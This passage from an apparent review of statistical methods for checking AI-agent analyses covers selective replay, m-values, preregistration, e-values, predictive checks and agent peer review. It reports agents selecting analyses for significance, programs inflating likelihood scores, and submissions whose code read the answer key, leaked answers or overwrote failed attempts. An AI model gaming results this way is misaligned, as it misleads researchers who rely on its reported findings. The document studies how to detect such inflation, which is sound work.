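1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value. The researcher saves the prompt, the agent's settings and the code for the reported analysis.
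2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. This is cheap because it needs no agent.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the saved analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and unfavourable ones.
4. Fresh agents with the original prompt each analyse one subsample, some from each group. Each agent commits to an analysis, states its statistical model and null hypothesis, and only then compares them with the original's. A match means that the two are the same apart from wording and notation.
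5. The researcher compares the match rates in the two groups and corrects the original p-value.

The subsamples contain no repeated rows, because an agent might notice duplicates and behave differently. In early tests, agents noticed that the data no longer matched the sample size in the documentation and spent time trying to reconcile the two. The researchers now update such numbers in every replay.

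### The correction

Let u be the reported p-value and S the event that the agent selects this analysis. If there is no real effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of u or less with probability u. For an analysis that the agent selected, the relevant probability is conditional on S, and Bayes' rule gives

P(p ≤ u | S) = P(p ≤ u) × P(S | p ≤ u) / P(S) = u × λ

The selection multiplier is the ratio λ = P(S | p ≤ u) / P(S). The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times λ, so a multiplier of 2.4 turns 0.03 into 0.072.

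To estimate λ, write a₁ for the match rate on favourable subsamples and a₀ for the rate on unfavourable ones. With no real effect, a fraction u of datasets would be favourable, so the overall selection rate is u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀. The correction becomes

corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

A simple case confirms the formula. Suppose an agent runs two independent tests and always reports the lower p-value. It selects each test half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when that test's p-value is 0.05 or less. The multiplier is therefore 0.975 / 0.5 = 1.95, which corrects a reported p-value of 0.05 to 0.0975. This matches the false-positive rate in the earlier example of testing only men or only women.

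GPT-6-Luna's analysis for the pro-immigration think tank shows the calculation on real data. The agent reported that a 10-point higher share of immigrants was associated with 4.6 points less support, on a 100-point scale, for government help for the unemployed, with p = 0.0123. Replays on subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries matched this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable cases and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The overall selection rate is 0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064, or about 0.065, which gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. Pooling the 1,000 replays would give a multiplier of only 1.4, because half of them used favourable subsamples, which would be rare if there were no effect.

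### Simulations

Gunsilius and colleagues count a corrected result as significant only if an upper 95% bound on the corrected p-value is below 0.05. The bound accounts for the limited number of replays. The table shows the share of datasets with a significant result before and after correction. In the first row, a simple program selected the lowest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. In the other rows, GPT-6-Luna made the selection.

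| Data | Reported p-value | After replay |
|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes, no effects, known selection rule | 22% | 4.2% |
| Simulated employment programme, no effects | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three published studies with placebo treatments | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Employment programme, real effect of 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Employment programme, real effect of 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction brings the false-positive rate close to 5% but reduces power. When the researchers reran the agents' analyses on new datasets with the 6.2-point effect, 67.9% of the results were significant, compared with 49.5% after replay. A team that can collect a second dataset of the same size would therefore do better to test the finding on it.

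The individual corrections for the employment programme are imprecise. Replays matched the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. In 19 of 99 cases without an effect, no replay matched, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Where they could estimate a multiplier, its median was 19, so a typical finding would need a reported p-value of about 0.0026 to reach 0.05 after correction.

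### The minimum-wage study

GPT-6-Luna also analysed the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The agent reported that New Jersey's minimum-wage increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant, with p = 0.0252. Replays matched its analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The multiplier of 1.72 raises the p-value to 0.043, which is still below 0.05, but the upper bound is 0.052, so the result narrowly fails the stricter test. Two stronger GPT models had multipliers of 1.79 and 1.98 and corrected p-values just above 0.05.

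The selection came from how the agents chose a measure of employment. They picked each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't. But they also had a default, the number of full-time-equivalent workers excluding managers, which they still chose 39% of the time when another measure gave a more significant result.

### Why an agent's own correction is not enough

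On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol adjusted for multiple testing by itself. It counted the 26 analyses it had run and applied a Holm correction, which multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of tests. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay raised it to 0.053.

The agent's adjustment is not guaranteed to be valid in general, because its list of tests depends on the data. Between 25% and 36% of GPT-6.1-Sol's replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. These are forking paths, analyses the agent would have chosen with different data, and a valid correction has to cover them. The agent's list was too short to do so, but correcting for it was enough to make the finding non-significant. The replays chose 129 different analyses in all, and correcting for only 38 tests raises the p-value from 0.027 to 1.

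Self-correction is also inconsistent. On 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time, but in 40 runs it corrected for 18 tests and in the other nine it made no correction. Under the agent's own corrections, 30 of the 49 findings stayed significant, compared with 39 under a correction based on how the agent selects that analysis.

### What replay assumes

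For the replays to cover the whole search, the researcher has to write the prompt without using the data and leave it unchanged. Rewording the prompt after a disappointing result adds a human selection step that the replays do not repeat. Starting 20 agents and keeping the best report also adds such a step, unless each replay also starts 20 agents and keeps the best.

The saved code must be correct, and agents must describe their analyses accurately, because a wrong description causes a false match or a missed one. For the minimum-wage data, a stronger model checked the matches. The sampled units, such as restaurants or whole countries, must also be independent, which excludes a single time series.

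The hardest assumption to check is that the multiplier measured on subsamples also holds for the full dataset. A modest effect on a competing outcome might lead an agent to choose that outcome in the full data but vanish in a small subsample, and more replays would not reveal this. The immigration agent's behaviour did change with the amount of data. It chose the same analysis in 13 of 20 reruns on the full dataset, but in only 16% of replays on favourable subsamples. The method tolerates a change in these rates if their ratio stays the same. Its proofs also require each subsample to be a small share of the data, but both applications used subsamples containing more than a third of it.

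### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

The m-value compares a reported result with other analyses of the same data. For a result t, such as an estimate divided by its standard error, Miao and colleagues define

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t)

The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values. An m-value of 0.05 means that 2.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. An analysis drawn at random from the collection would have an m-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

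Agentic Bootstrap produces the collection. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and one neutral persona, and several agents run under each persona. On the immigration question, the researchers added 20 neutral agents to the 40 with opposing beliefs and pooled every model, not just the reported ones. About 4,400 of the 6,000 models passed an automated check for technical problems and major methodological errors. The central 95% of estimates from the models that passed covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the confidence interval from a typical analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error.

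Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by 42 human teams in this collection. Of these, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses were in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

This pattern fits selective reporting, but it has other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The agents' analyses had also passed a methodological review, whereas the researchers selected the human ones only by the team's stated belief and whether a usable result was available. Some human results may therefore be extreme because the analyses behind them were unusual or wrong, even if nobody searched for an extreme result.

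The m-value also depends on which personas are in the collection. Adding personas with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme negative estimate look ordinary. Rebuilding the collection with another company's agent gave the same classification at the 5% level for 93% of the human analyses. This is reassuring about the choice of agent, but it doesn't address the choice of personas.

A typical result can still be wrong, because every analysis in the collection can share an error. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the data file distributed with the m-value study assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They suspect that the error arose when the file was prepared for release and that it did not affect the published results. If a thousand agents analysed such a file, their results could agree closely and all be wrong, and no m-value would reveal the error. Conversely, the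 only analysis that handles a problem correctly may be an outlier with a tiny m-value.

A typical result does not rule out selection either. The think-tank analysis had an m-value of 0.23 among 811 analyses by agents with different stated aims, but its multiplier of 2.42 shows that the agent favoured it when it looked significant.

### Preregistration

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. An agent that follows a complete plan has nothing to select, but it also loses the ability to respond to what it finds, which is much of the reason for using an agent.

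Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies in which AI agents are the participants. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, the rules for invalid answers and the planned tests, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If a later step depends on early results, they write the rule for it in advance, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Vaccaro accepts that a plan can commit researchers to an analysis they later think is worse, and allows them to depart from it if they disclose and explain the change.

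The template also suits automated model discovery, because a researcher can preregister a search without knowing which model it will find. The plan would fix the proposer, prompt, scoring rule, number of rounds and data split. This would provide the fixed prompt that selective replay needs, but it would not remove the inflation that the search produces.

Researchers can also cheat by trying many analyses privately and then registering the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this for studies that use a language model to label data. The researcher registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so they cannot tune the prompt to that model beforehand.

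The researchers tested the idea on tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged which of two daily food diaries contained fewer calories, and the second day was the correct answer about half the time. The researchers counted a combination of prompt and settings as a successful hack if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. Of 44 hacks, 32 (73%) failed on the next model. In another task, spotting AI-written peer reviews, 74% of hacks failed. In a preregistered run on a model released later, six of seven hacks failed.

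Some of these hacks were probably chance, because the 53% threshold is below the 59% that a significance test on 100 pairs would require. Comparing the hacks with the base rate, the share of all usable runs that reached the threshold, is more informative. On the diaries the base rate was 24%, and 27% of the hacks reached the threshold again on the next model, so tuning to the old model gained almost nothing on the new one. Tuning gained more in the peer-review task, where 26% of hacks carried over against a base rate of 12%.

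The median wait between releases is only about ten days, but the researcher has to accept whichever qualifying model comes next. For model discovery, committing to a future proposer would stop a user from tuning the prompt to a known one, but the new proposer could still run its own search of the data, or might already have been trained on the dataset.

### Sequential tests with e-values

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and when the null hypothesis is true, it averages at most one and so has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. A researcher can multiply successive e-values together. If each one still averages at most one under the null hypothesis, given all earlier results, the running product also has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when the null hypothesis is true. An agent can therefore decide after each test whether to run another without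 inflating the error rate.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to hypotheses proposed by language models. In its system, POPPER, agents derive testable implications of a hypothesis, then design and run a test for each. POPPER converts the p-values into e-values and stops when their product is large enough. One standard conversion is 1 / (2√p), which turns p = 0.01 into 5 and p = 0.5 into 0.71. Two results of p = 0.01 give a product of 25, enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Weak results count too, so if the agent had continued, a further result of p = 0.5 would have lowered the product to about 18.

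The guarantee fails if an agent looks at the data before designing a test on them, because the p-value is then no longer valid given what the agent has seen. A test can also mislead if it has little to do with the hypothesis, so POPPER checks tests for relevance. The 5% limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so a proposer that submits 1,000 false hypotheses could have about 50 accepted.

### Marginal likelihoods and held-out scores

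E-values apply to marginal likelihoods most directly, because the Bayes factor for a normalised model fixed in advance, against a fully specified null model, is itself an e-value. The proposer may revise its model during the search, provided each version is scored only on data that arrived after the proposer wrote it.

Suppose the first ten coin tosses include seven heads, and the proposer then writes 0.7 into its program. If the next ten tosses also include seven heads, they favour the program over a fair coin by a factor of 2.3. Counting all 20 tosses would give 5.2, but the first ten were already used to set the constant. The program that copies every toss gains nothing under this rule, because it would have to guess the later tosses. The rule requires programs to be normalised.

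Selective replay is harder to adapt. It relies on a valid p-value having the same distribution at every sample size when there is no effect. A Bayes factor's distribution changes with sample size, so few small subsamples might reach the value from the full dataset. The replays must also choose the same analysis fairly often, but a proposer that writes free-form programs with constants tuned to the data may never write the same program twice.

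A cruder kind of replay avoids both problems. The evaluator simulates datasets of the original size from the null model, runs the whole search on each, and counts how often the winning model's lead is at least as large as it was on the real data. The copying program would beat a fair coin by a factor of a million on every simulated dataset, so the same lead on the real data would not be unusual. But the evaluator must run at least 19 complete searches to reach a p-value of 0.05, and needs a null model that describes the data fully.

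Nested cross-validation is the equivalent of replay for held-out scores, as it also repeats the search. The m-value can rank any number, but ranking the winning model's score is uninformative because the search selected that score for being extreme. It makes more sense to rank the model's conclusion, such as an estimated effect or a forecast, among those of other models that fit about as well.

Cost limits all the methods that rerun an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues used 1,000 replays for the immigration result and 3,000 for the minimum wage. In their experiments, using a pilot batch to allocate replays between favourable and unfavourable subsamples cut the number needed by a factor of three to five. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different agent and task, 1,000 replays would cost about $1,700 and 3,000 about $5,000. An Agentic Bootstrap costs about $100 and can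 be reused for every claim on the same question, whereas selective replay must be repeated for each reported analysis. If a single search takes hours, even 19 reruns may be too many, and an evaluator may have to settle for a correction based on existing scores, such as McLatchie and Vehtari's.

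## Testing the chosen model against simulations, critics and new data

Correcting a score for the search does not show where the chosen model goes wrong, so an evaluator can also simulate data from the model, look for patterns it fails to reproduce, or run a new experiment. These checks do not rely on the score used to choose the model, but most miss some kinds of inflation.

### Predictive checks

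In a predictive check, the evaluator simulates datasets from a model and compares them with the real data or with what scientists already know. A prior predictive check draws the parameter values from the prior, before any fitting, while a posterior predictive check draws them from the posterior. The evaluator chooses a test statistic, a single number that summarises a dataset, and calculates it for the real dataset and each simulated one. The p-value of the check is the share of simulated datasets with a value at least as extreme as the real dataset's.

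Suppose that in the 20 coin tosses, all 14 heads came before the 6 tails. None of the scores for the coin model with a uniform prior would change, because its likelihood depends only on the number of heads. But the number of switches between heads and tails does reveal a problem. The observed sequence switches once, while sequences simulated from the fitted model switch about eight times on average, and only about 0.8% of them switch at most once. The chance of heads probably changed partway through, which this model cannot represent.

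Whether a check reveals a problem depends on the statistic used. Checking the number of heads would reveal no problem, because fitting has already adjusted the chance of heads, and the simulated sequences average 13.6 heads. Posterior predictive checks use the same data for fitting and testing, so they tend to be easy to pass, and passing one is only weak evidence for a model.

The program that copies every toss passes any posterior predictive check, since each dataset it simulates is identical to the real one. A prior predictive check reveals the problem, because the program reproduces the observed sequence even before it is fitted. Prior checks also reveal very wide priors. In the earlier example with 25 measurements, a prior standard deviation of 1,000 gives an average between −10 and 10 in fewer than 1% of simulated datasets. If a scientist knows that averages outside this range are impossible,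 the prior is unreasonable, and so is the resulting support for the rival model with a mean of zero.

### Automated critics

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the BoxLM team, automates the choice of test statistics. Its critic is a version of GPT-4 that receives a description of the dataset and the statistical model's code, but neither the data nor the model's predictions. In most of the experiments, the critic writes 24 test statistics as short Python functions. Ordinary code applies each function to the real data and to datasets simulated from the fitted model, calculates a p-value, and adjusts it for the number of tests. A language model then describes each significant problem in words for whoever revises the model.

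Because the critic writes its tests without seeing the data, the adjustment covers every test it could have reported. This avoids the forking paths that arise when an agent reads the data first, unless the critic memorized the dataset during training.

Li and colleagues measured false alarms by checking correct models, and measured detection by checking models with a planted fault, such as a bell curve fitted to data with many extreme values. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen significance threshold. At any given false-alarm rate, CriticAL detected more of the faults than a fixed check of the mean and variance. That check is a weak baseline because a fitted bell curve matches the mean and variance of almost any dataset. CriticAL proposed statistics such as kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. The experiment used six pairings of model and data with 20 datasets for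 each, which was too few to measure a false-alarm rate near 1% precisely.

False alarms also depend on the number of simulations. CriticAL's formula gives a p-value of zero if no simulated dataset is as extreme as the real one, and the p-value stays zero when multiplied by 24 to correct for testing 24 statistics. With 100 simulations, this would happen by chance about 1% of the time for each statistic, so 24 statistics could raise a false alarm on up to 24% of correct models. Running several thousand simulations largely removes the problem.

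Another experiment used simulated radon levels that depended on uranium and on whether the measurement came from a basement. The initial model omitted the floor variable, and the dataset included two irrelevant columns, county and soil. CriticAL produced 20 critiques and kept the five significant ones. Four identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth identified an error in the range of values but not its cause. A critic given the data and predictions but no tests to run gave generic advice, and the revisions that followed often added every available column.

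Li and colleagues also used the critiques to revise models that experts had written for real data. On 82% of the datasets, the revised model beat the original by more than two standard errors. However, the comparison used leave-one-out scores and compared the best of several revisions with a single original, so selection may explain part of the improvement.

A critic's tests also stop being independent once the proposer acts on them. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), the critic applies CriticAL's method to the current best model of human behaviour so that the next round of models can fix the failures. This is good modelling practice, but passing those tests after revision is only weak evidence for a model. A final check needs statistics that did not guide the search.

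### Simulation-based calibration

The software that fits a model can also be wrong. Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues described in 2018, tests it in four steps.

1. The evaluator draws a parameter value from the prior.
2. The model simulates a dataset using that value.
3. The software fits the model to the simulated dataset and returns, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. The evaluator counts how many of the draws lie below the original value.

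If the fit is correct, the original value and the 99 draws all come from the same posterior, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The evaluator repeats the steps a few hundred times and examines the counts. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean the posterior is too narrow.

This test doesn't use the real data, so it cannot show whether a model fits them. It can show that an estimated marginal likelihood may be unreliable, as with the centred eight-schools program, where the approximate posterior misses the funnel. It can also detect some likelihood hacking. A term that adds 10 nats when the chance of heads is close to one half pulls the posterior towards one half without affecting the simulated tosses, which makes the counts uneven. Double counting narrows the posterior and has a similar effect. A constant bonus changes neither the posterior nor the simulations, so the test doesn't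 detect it.

### Running the whole search where there is nothing to find

These checks examine one finished model, whereas the cruder kind of replay tests the whole search by rerunning it on data simulated from a null model. An evaluator without a full null model can instead shuffle the outcome column, so that it no longer matches the predictors, and rerun the search. The winning scores on the shuffled data show what the search can reach by chance.

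Simulated data with a known effect test for the opposite error, missing a real effect. For example, a system that gives flexible models very wide priors will often make this error.

| Source of inflation | Prior predictive check | Posterior predictive check | Simulation-based calibration | Rerunning the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus | misses | misses | misses | catches |
| Bonus that depends on a parameter | misses | sometimes catches | catches | catches |
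| Constants copied from the data | catches | misses | misses | catches |
| Very wide prior | catches | misses | misses | catches if the data contain an effect |
| Best of 50 noise predictors | misses | misses | misses | catches |

The last column assumes that the system uses the same trick in the reruns, but a rare exploit might not reappear. Reruns also cannot correct for a dataset that the proposer memorised in training, because the proposer would recognise the real data but not the shuffled version. Shuffling is unsuitable for time series, where the order of the rows matters.

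### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives a discovery system data from a simulator whose law the evaluator knows. BoxingGym contains simple problems from fields such as ecology and psychology, including versions of the dugong and peregrine problems. NewtonBench alters familiar laws of physics, and LLM-SRBench rewrites known equations in unfamiliar forms or adds invented terms, so a language model cannot just recite the answer. These benchmarks measure how reliable a system is in general, but they cannot confirm any particular model it finds in real data.

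Benchmarks often score predictions, but a wrong formula can predict well. Suppose the true law is x / (10 + x) and every experiment uses a value of x between 0 and 1. The straight line 0.095x stays within 5% of the true value throughout that range. At x = 100, the line predicts 9.5, but the true value is 0.91.

*Model Discovery Agent* gives examples from ChemBench, a set of simulated enzyme reactions. In one task, the system returned the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors, one for acidity and two for concentrations. This formula still passed because its prediction error was 0.033, below the benchmark's limit of 0.05. In another task, a rival system passed with a formula that used all seven inputs, although the true law used only two.

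Yuh and colleagues checked the formulas returned by their system, Bayesian Model Discovery. Their strict test accepts a formula only if it is algebraically equivalent to the true one, apart from how it expresses its constants. A quadratic fails if the true formula is a straight line, even though setting one coefficient to zero would make it a line. On three of their four benchmarks, they also replaced the variable names with labels such as X₁ and withheld the task descriptions, which makes it harder for the proposer to recall a textbook law by recognizing the subject.

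In one experiment, the researchers tested choosing a formula separately from proposing one. Claude Opus 5.5 saw 10 observations and wrote 11 candidate formulas, and the researchers added the true one. Claude then chose from the 12 using 20 observations. Separately, numerical software fitted all 12 under fixed priors and chose the one with the highest marginal likelihood. The table shows how many times each method chose the true formula.

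| Benchmark | Runs | Language model's choice | Highest marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| BoxingGym | 27 | 5 | 17 |
| ForceBench (forces and motion) | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| NewtonBench | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| All | 217 | 172 (79.3%) | 184 (84.8%) |

The marginal likelihood did better overall, though it did worse than the language model on NewtonBench. It still chose a wrong formula in 33 of the 217 runs in which the right one was available. In ordinary use, nobody adds the true formula to the list, so the system also fails whenever the proposer does not generate it.

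A model can also have the correct formula but the wrong constants. In earlier tests on a difficult reaction with two substrates, Yuh and colleagues supplied the true formula and let the software fit two constants to 27 sets of observations. One constant had a true value of 50, but the estimates ranged from about 11 to 28, and none of the 90% intervals included 50. The system's default prior for positive constants probably contributed, because its centre is 3.9 standard deviations below 50 on a log scale.

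### Probabilities within a pool

In a full run, Bayesian Model Discovery keeps a pool of up to 12 formulas. The proposer reads all the observations so far, the formulas in the pool with their probabilities, and the pattern of their errors, then usually offers three new formulas. The system fits the new formulas to all the data and keeps the 12 with the highest marginal likelihoods. It calculates the probability of formula m as

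p(m) = Z(m) / Σ Z(j)

where Z is the marginal likelihood and the sum covers only the pool. If the true formula is missing, the probabilities of the others still add up to one. The observations that prompted a new formula also count towards its marginal likelihood, as they do in ModelSMC, so a high probability may partly reflect the search.

In one of the earlier runs, a formula entered the pool at round 9 with more than 99.9999% of the probability but had dropped out by round 28. Other versions of the same law had replaced it, so the scientific conclusion survived in this case. Still, 99.9999% was clearly not the probability that this formula was correct.

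### New experiments

The strongest check uses data collected after the proposer wrote the model, because nobody could have tuned a constant, a prior or the choice of winning model to measurements that did not yet exist. The proposer also cannot have memorised the result, unless the experiment repeats a published one. The evaluator still has to score the prediction with trusted code, because an unnormalised program can get an inflated score on new data too.

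A new measurement is not informative if the rival models predict the same result. Yuh and colleagues give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule on which the enzyme acts, called the substrate, or it may attach to another part of the enzyme. Let S be the amount of substrate, in units chosen so that the undisturbed reaction runs at half its maximum speed when S = 1. For one particular dose, the reaction rates as a share of the maximum are

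competing: S / (2 + S)

attaching elsewhere: S / (2 + 2S)

At S = 0.1, the models predict 0.048 and 0.045. If measurements have a standard deviation of 0.05, a scientist could not tell the models apart without very many repeats. At S = 100, the predictions are 0.98 and 0.50, and one measurement is enough to distinguish them.

Bayesian Model Discovery automates this choice by calculating the expected information gain of each possible experiment x:

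gain(x) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; θ | M)

Here Y is the outcome of the experiment, M is the model and θ are its parameters. The first term is the expected information, in nats, that the outcome gives about which model is right. The second is the expected information about the parameters within each model. If the two drug models start out equally likely, the first term is about 0.0002 nats at S = 0.1 and almost log 2, or 0.69 nats, at S = 100, where log 2 is the maximum for a choice between two equally likely models. Model Discovery Agent uses a simpler approximation, which picks the experiment where the models' predictions differ most after weighting each model by its probability.

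In one set of runs by Yuh and colleagues, choosing experiments by information gain instead of at random cut the final prediction error by half on ChemBench, by a factor of more than 5 on BoxingGym and by a factor of about 400 on ForceBench. But better predictions did not guarantee well-calibrated uncertainty. In one ChemBench run, 90% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time when experiments were chosen by information gain and 90% of the time when they were chosen at random.

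Model Discovery Agent also uses new results to check whether its list of models is adequate. If the best model predicts a new experiment badly, or fits the existing data badly, the system requests more models from the proposer. In one ChemBench task this happened after 6 and 15 experiments, and the second request produced a model that sharply reduced the error. But the result that prompted the new models cannot also be used to test them, so at least one further experiment is needed to test the final model.

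Both systems ran their experiments on simulators, where measurements take almost no effort, unlike in real experiments. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes students at the University of Washington using AutoDiscovery, an agent that ranks its findings by how surprising they are. This ranking favours flukes and data errors as well as real discoveries. In data on lithium-ion batteries, the agent found signs that the tests used to measure ageing may speed it up. This was only a correlation, and confirming it would take a controlled experiment. Another group compared a hypothesis about light-sensitive proteins with its own laboratory results, and the pattern held for every design it had tested. A harder test would be to try new designs that the hypothesis predicts will fail.

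*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, costly and only partly informative. An evaluator may therefore get few chances to challenge a model, which makes the choice of experiment more important.

### Audit trails

Even when an experiment is sound, the report can give the wrong number. An audit trail helps catch such errors by linking each reported number to the code and output that produced it. The method in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) extracts numbers from papers written by AI agents and traces them to the agents' result files. This can expose an invented number or a real one attributed to the wrong experiment.

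An audit trail cannot show that a reported number measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, the coin program with a constant bonus does output a log marginal likelihood of −4.40, so an auditor would find that figure in the files. To make missing runs visible, *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) recommends that agents also export a list of the runs they were supposed to carry out and a record of what each claim requires. The paper warns that any measure based on these records would become a target for optimisation.

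An auditor can also repeat the work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer from a different model family than the agent reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

### What agent reviewers caught

The largest test of such reviewing so far appears in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors released in November 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million numbers to output files. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

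Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. In one trial at a journal run by agents, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the reviewers could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

Reading the code was more effective. While the reviewers were offline, the agent editing the journal inspected the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each. One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another study's prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and a third's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to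 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. Reviewers' objections are therefore useful, but someone has to run the code to find out whether they change the conclusion.

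The agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Maier adds that many agents ran on the same model families and so shared blind spots. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that draws reviewers from different model families where possible to reduce this problem. The server also publishes a log of every submission, review and decision, so outsiders can examine what the reviewers missed.
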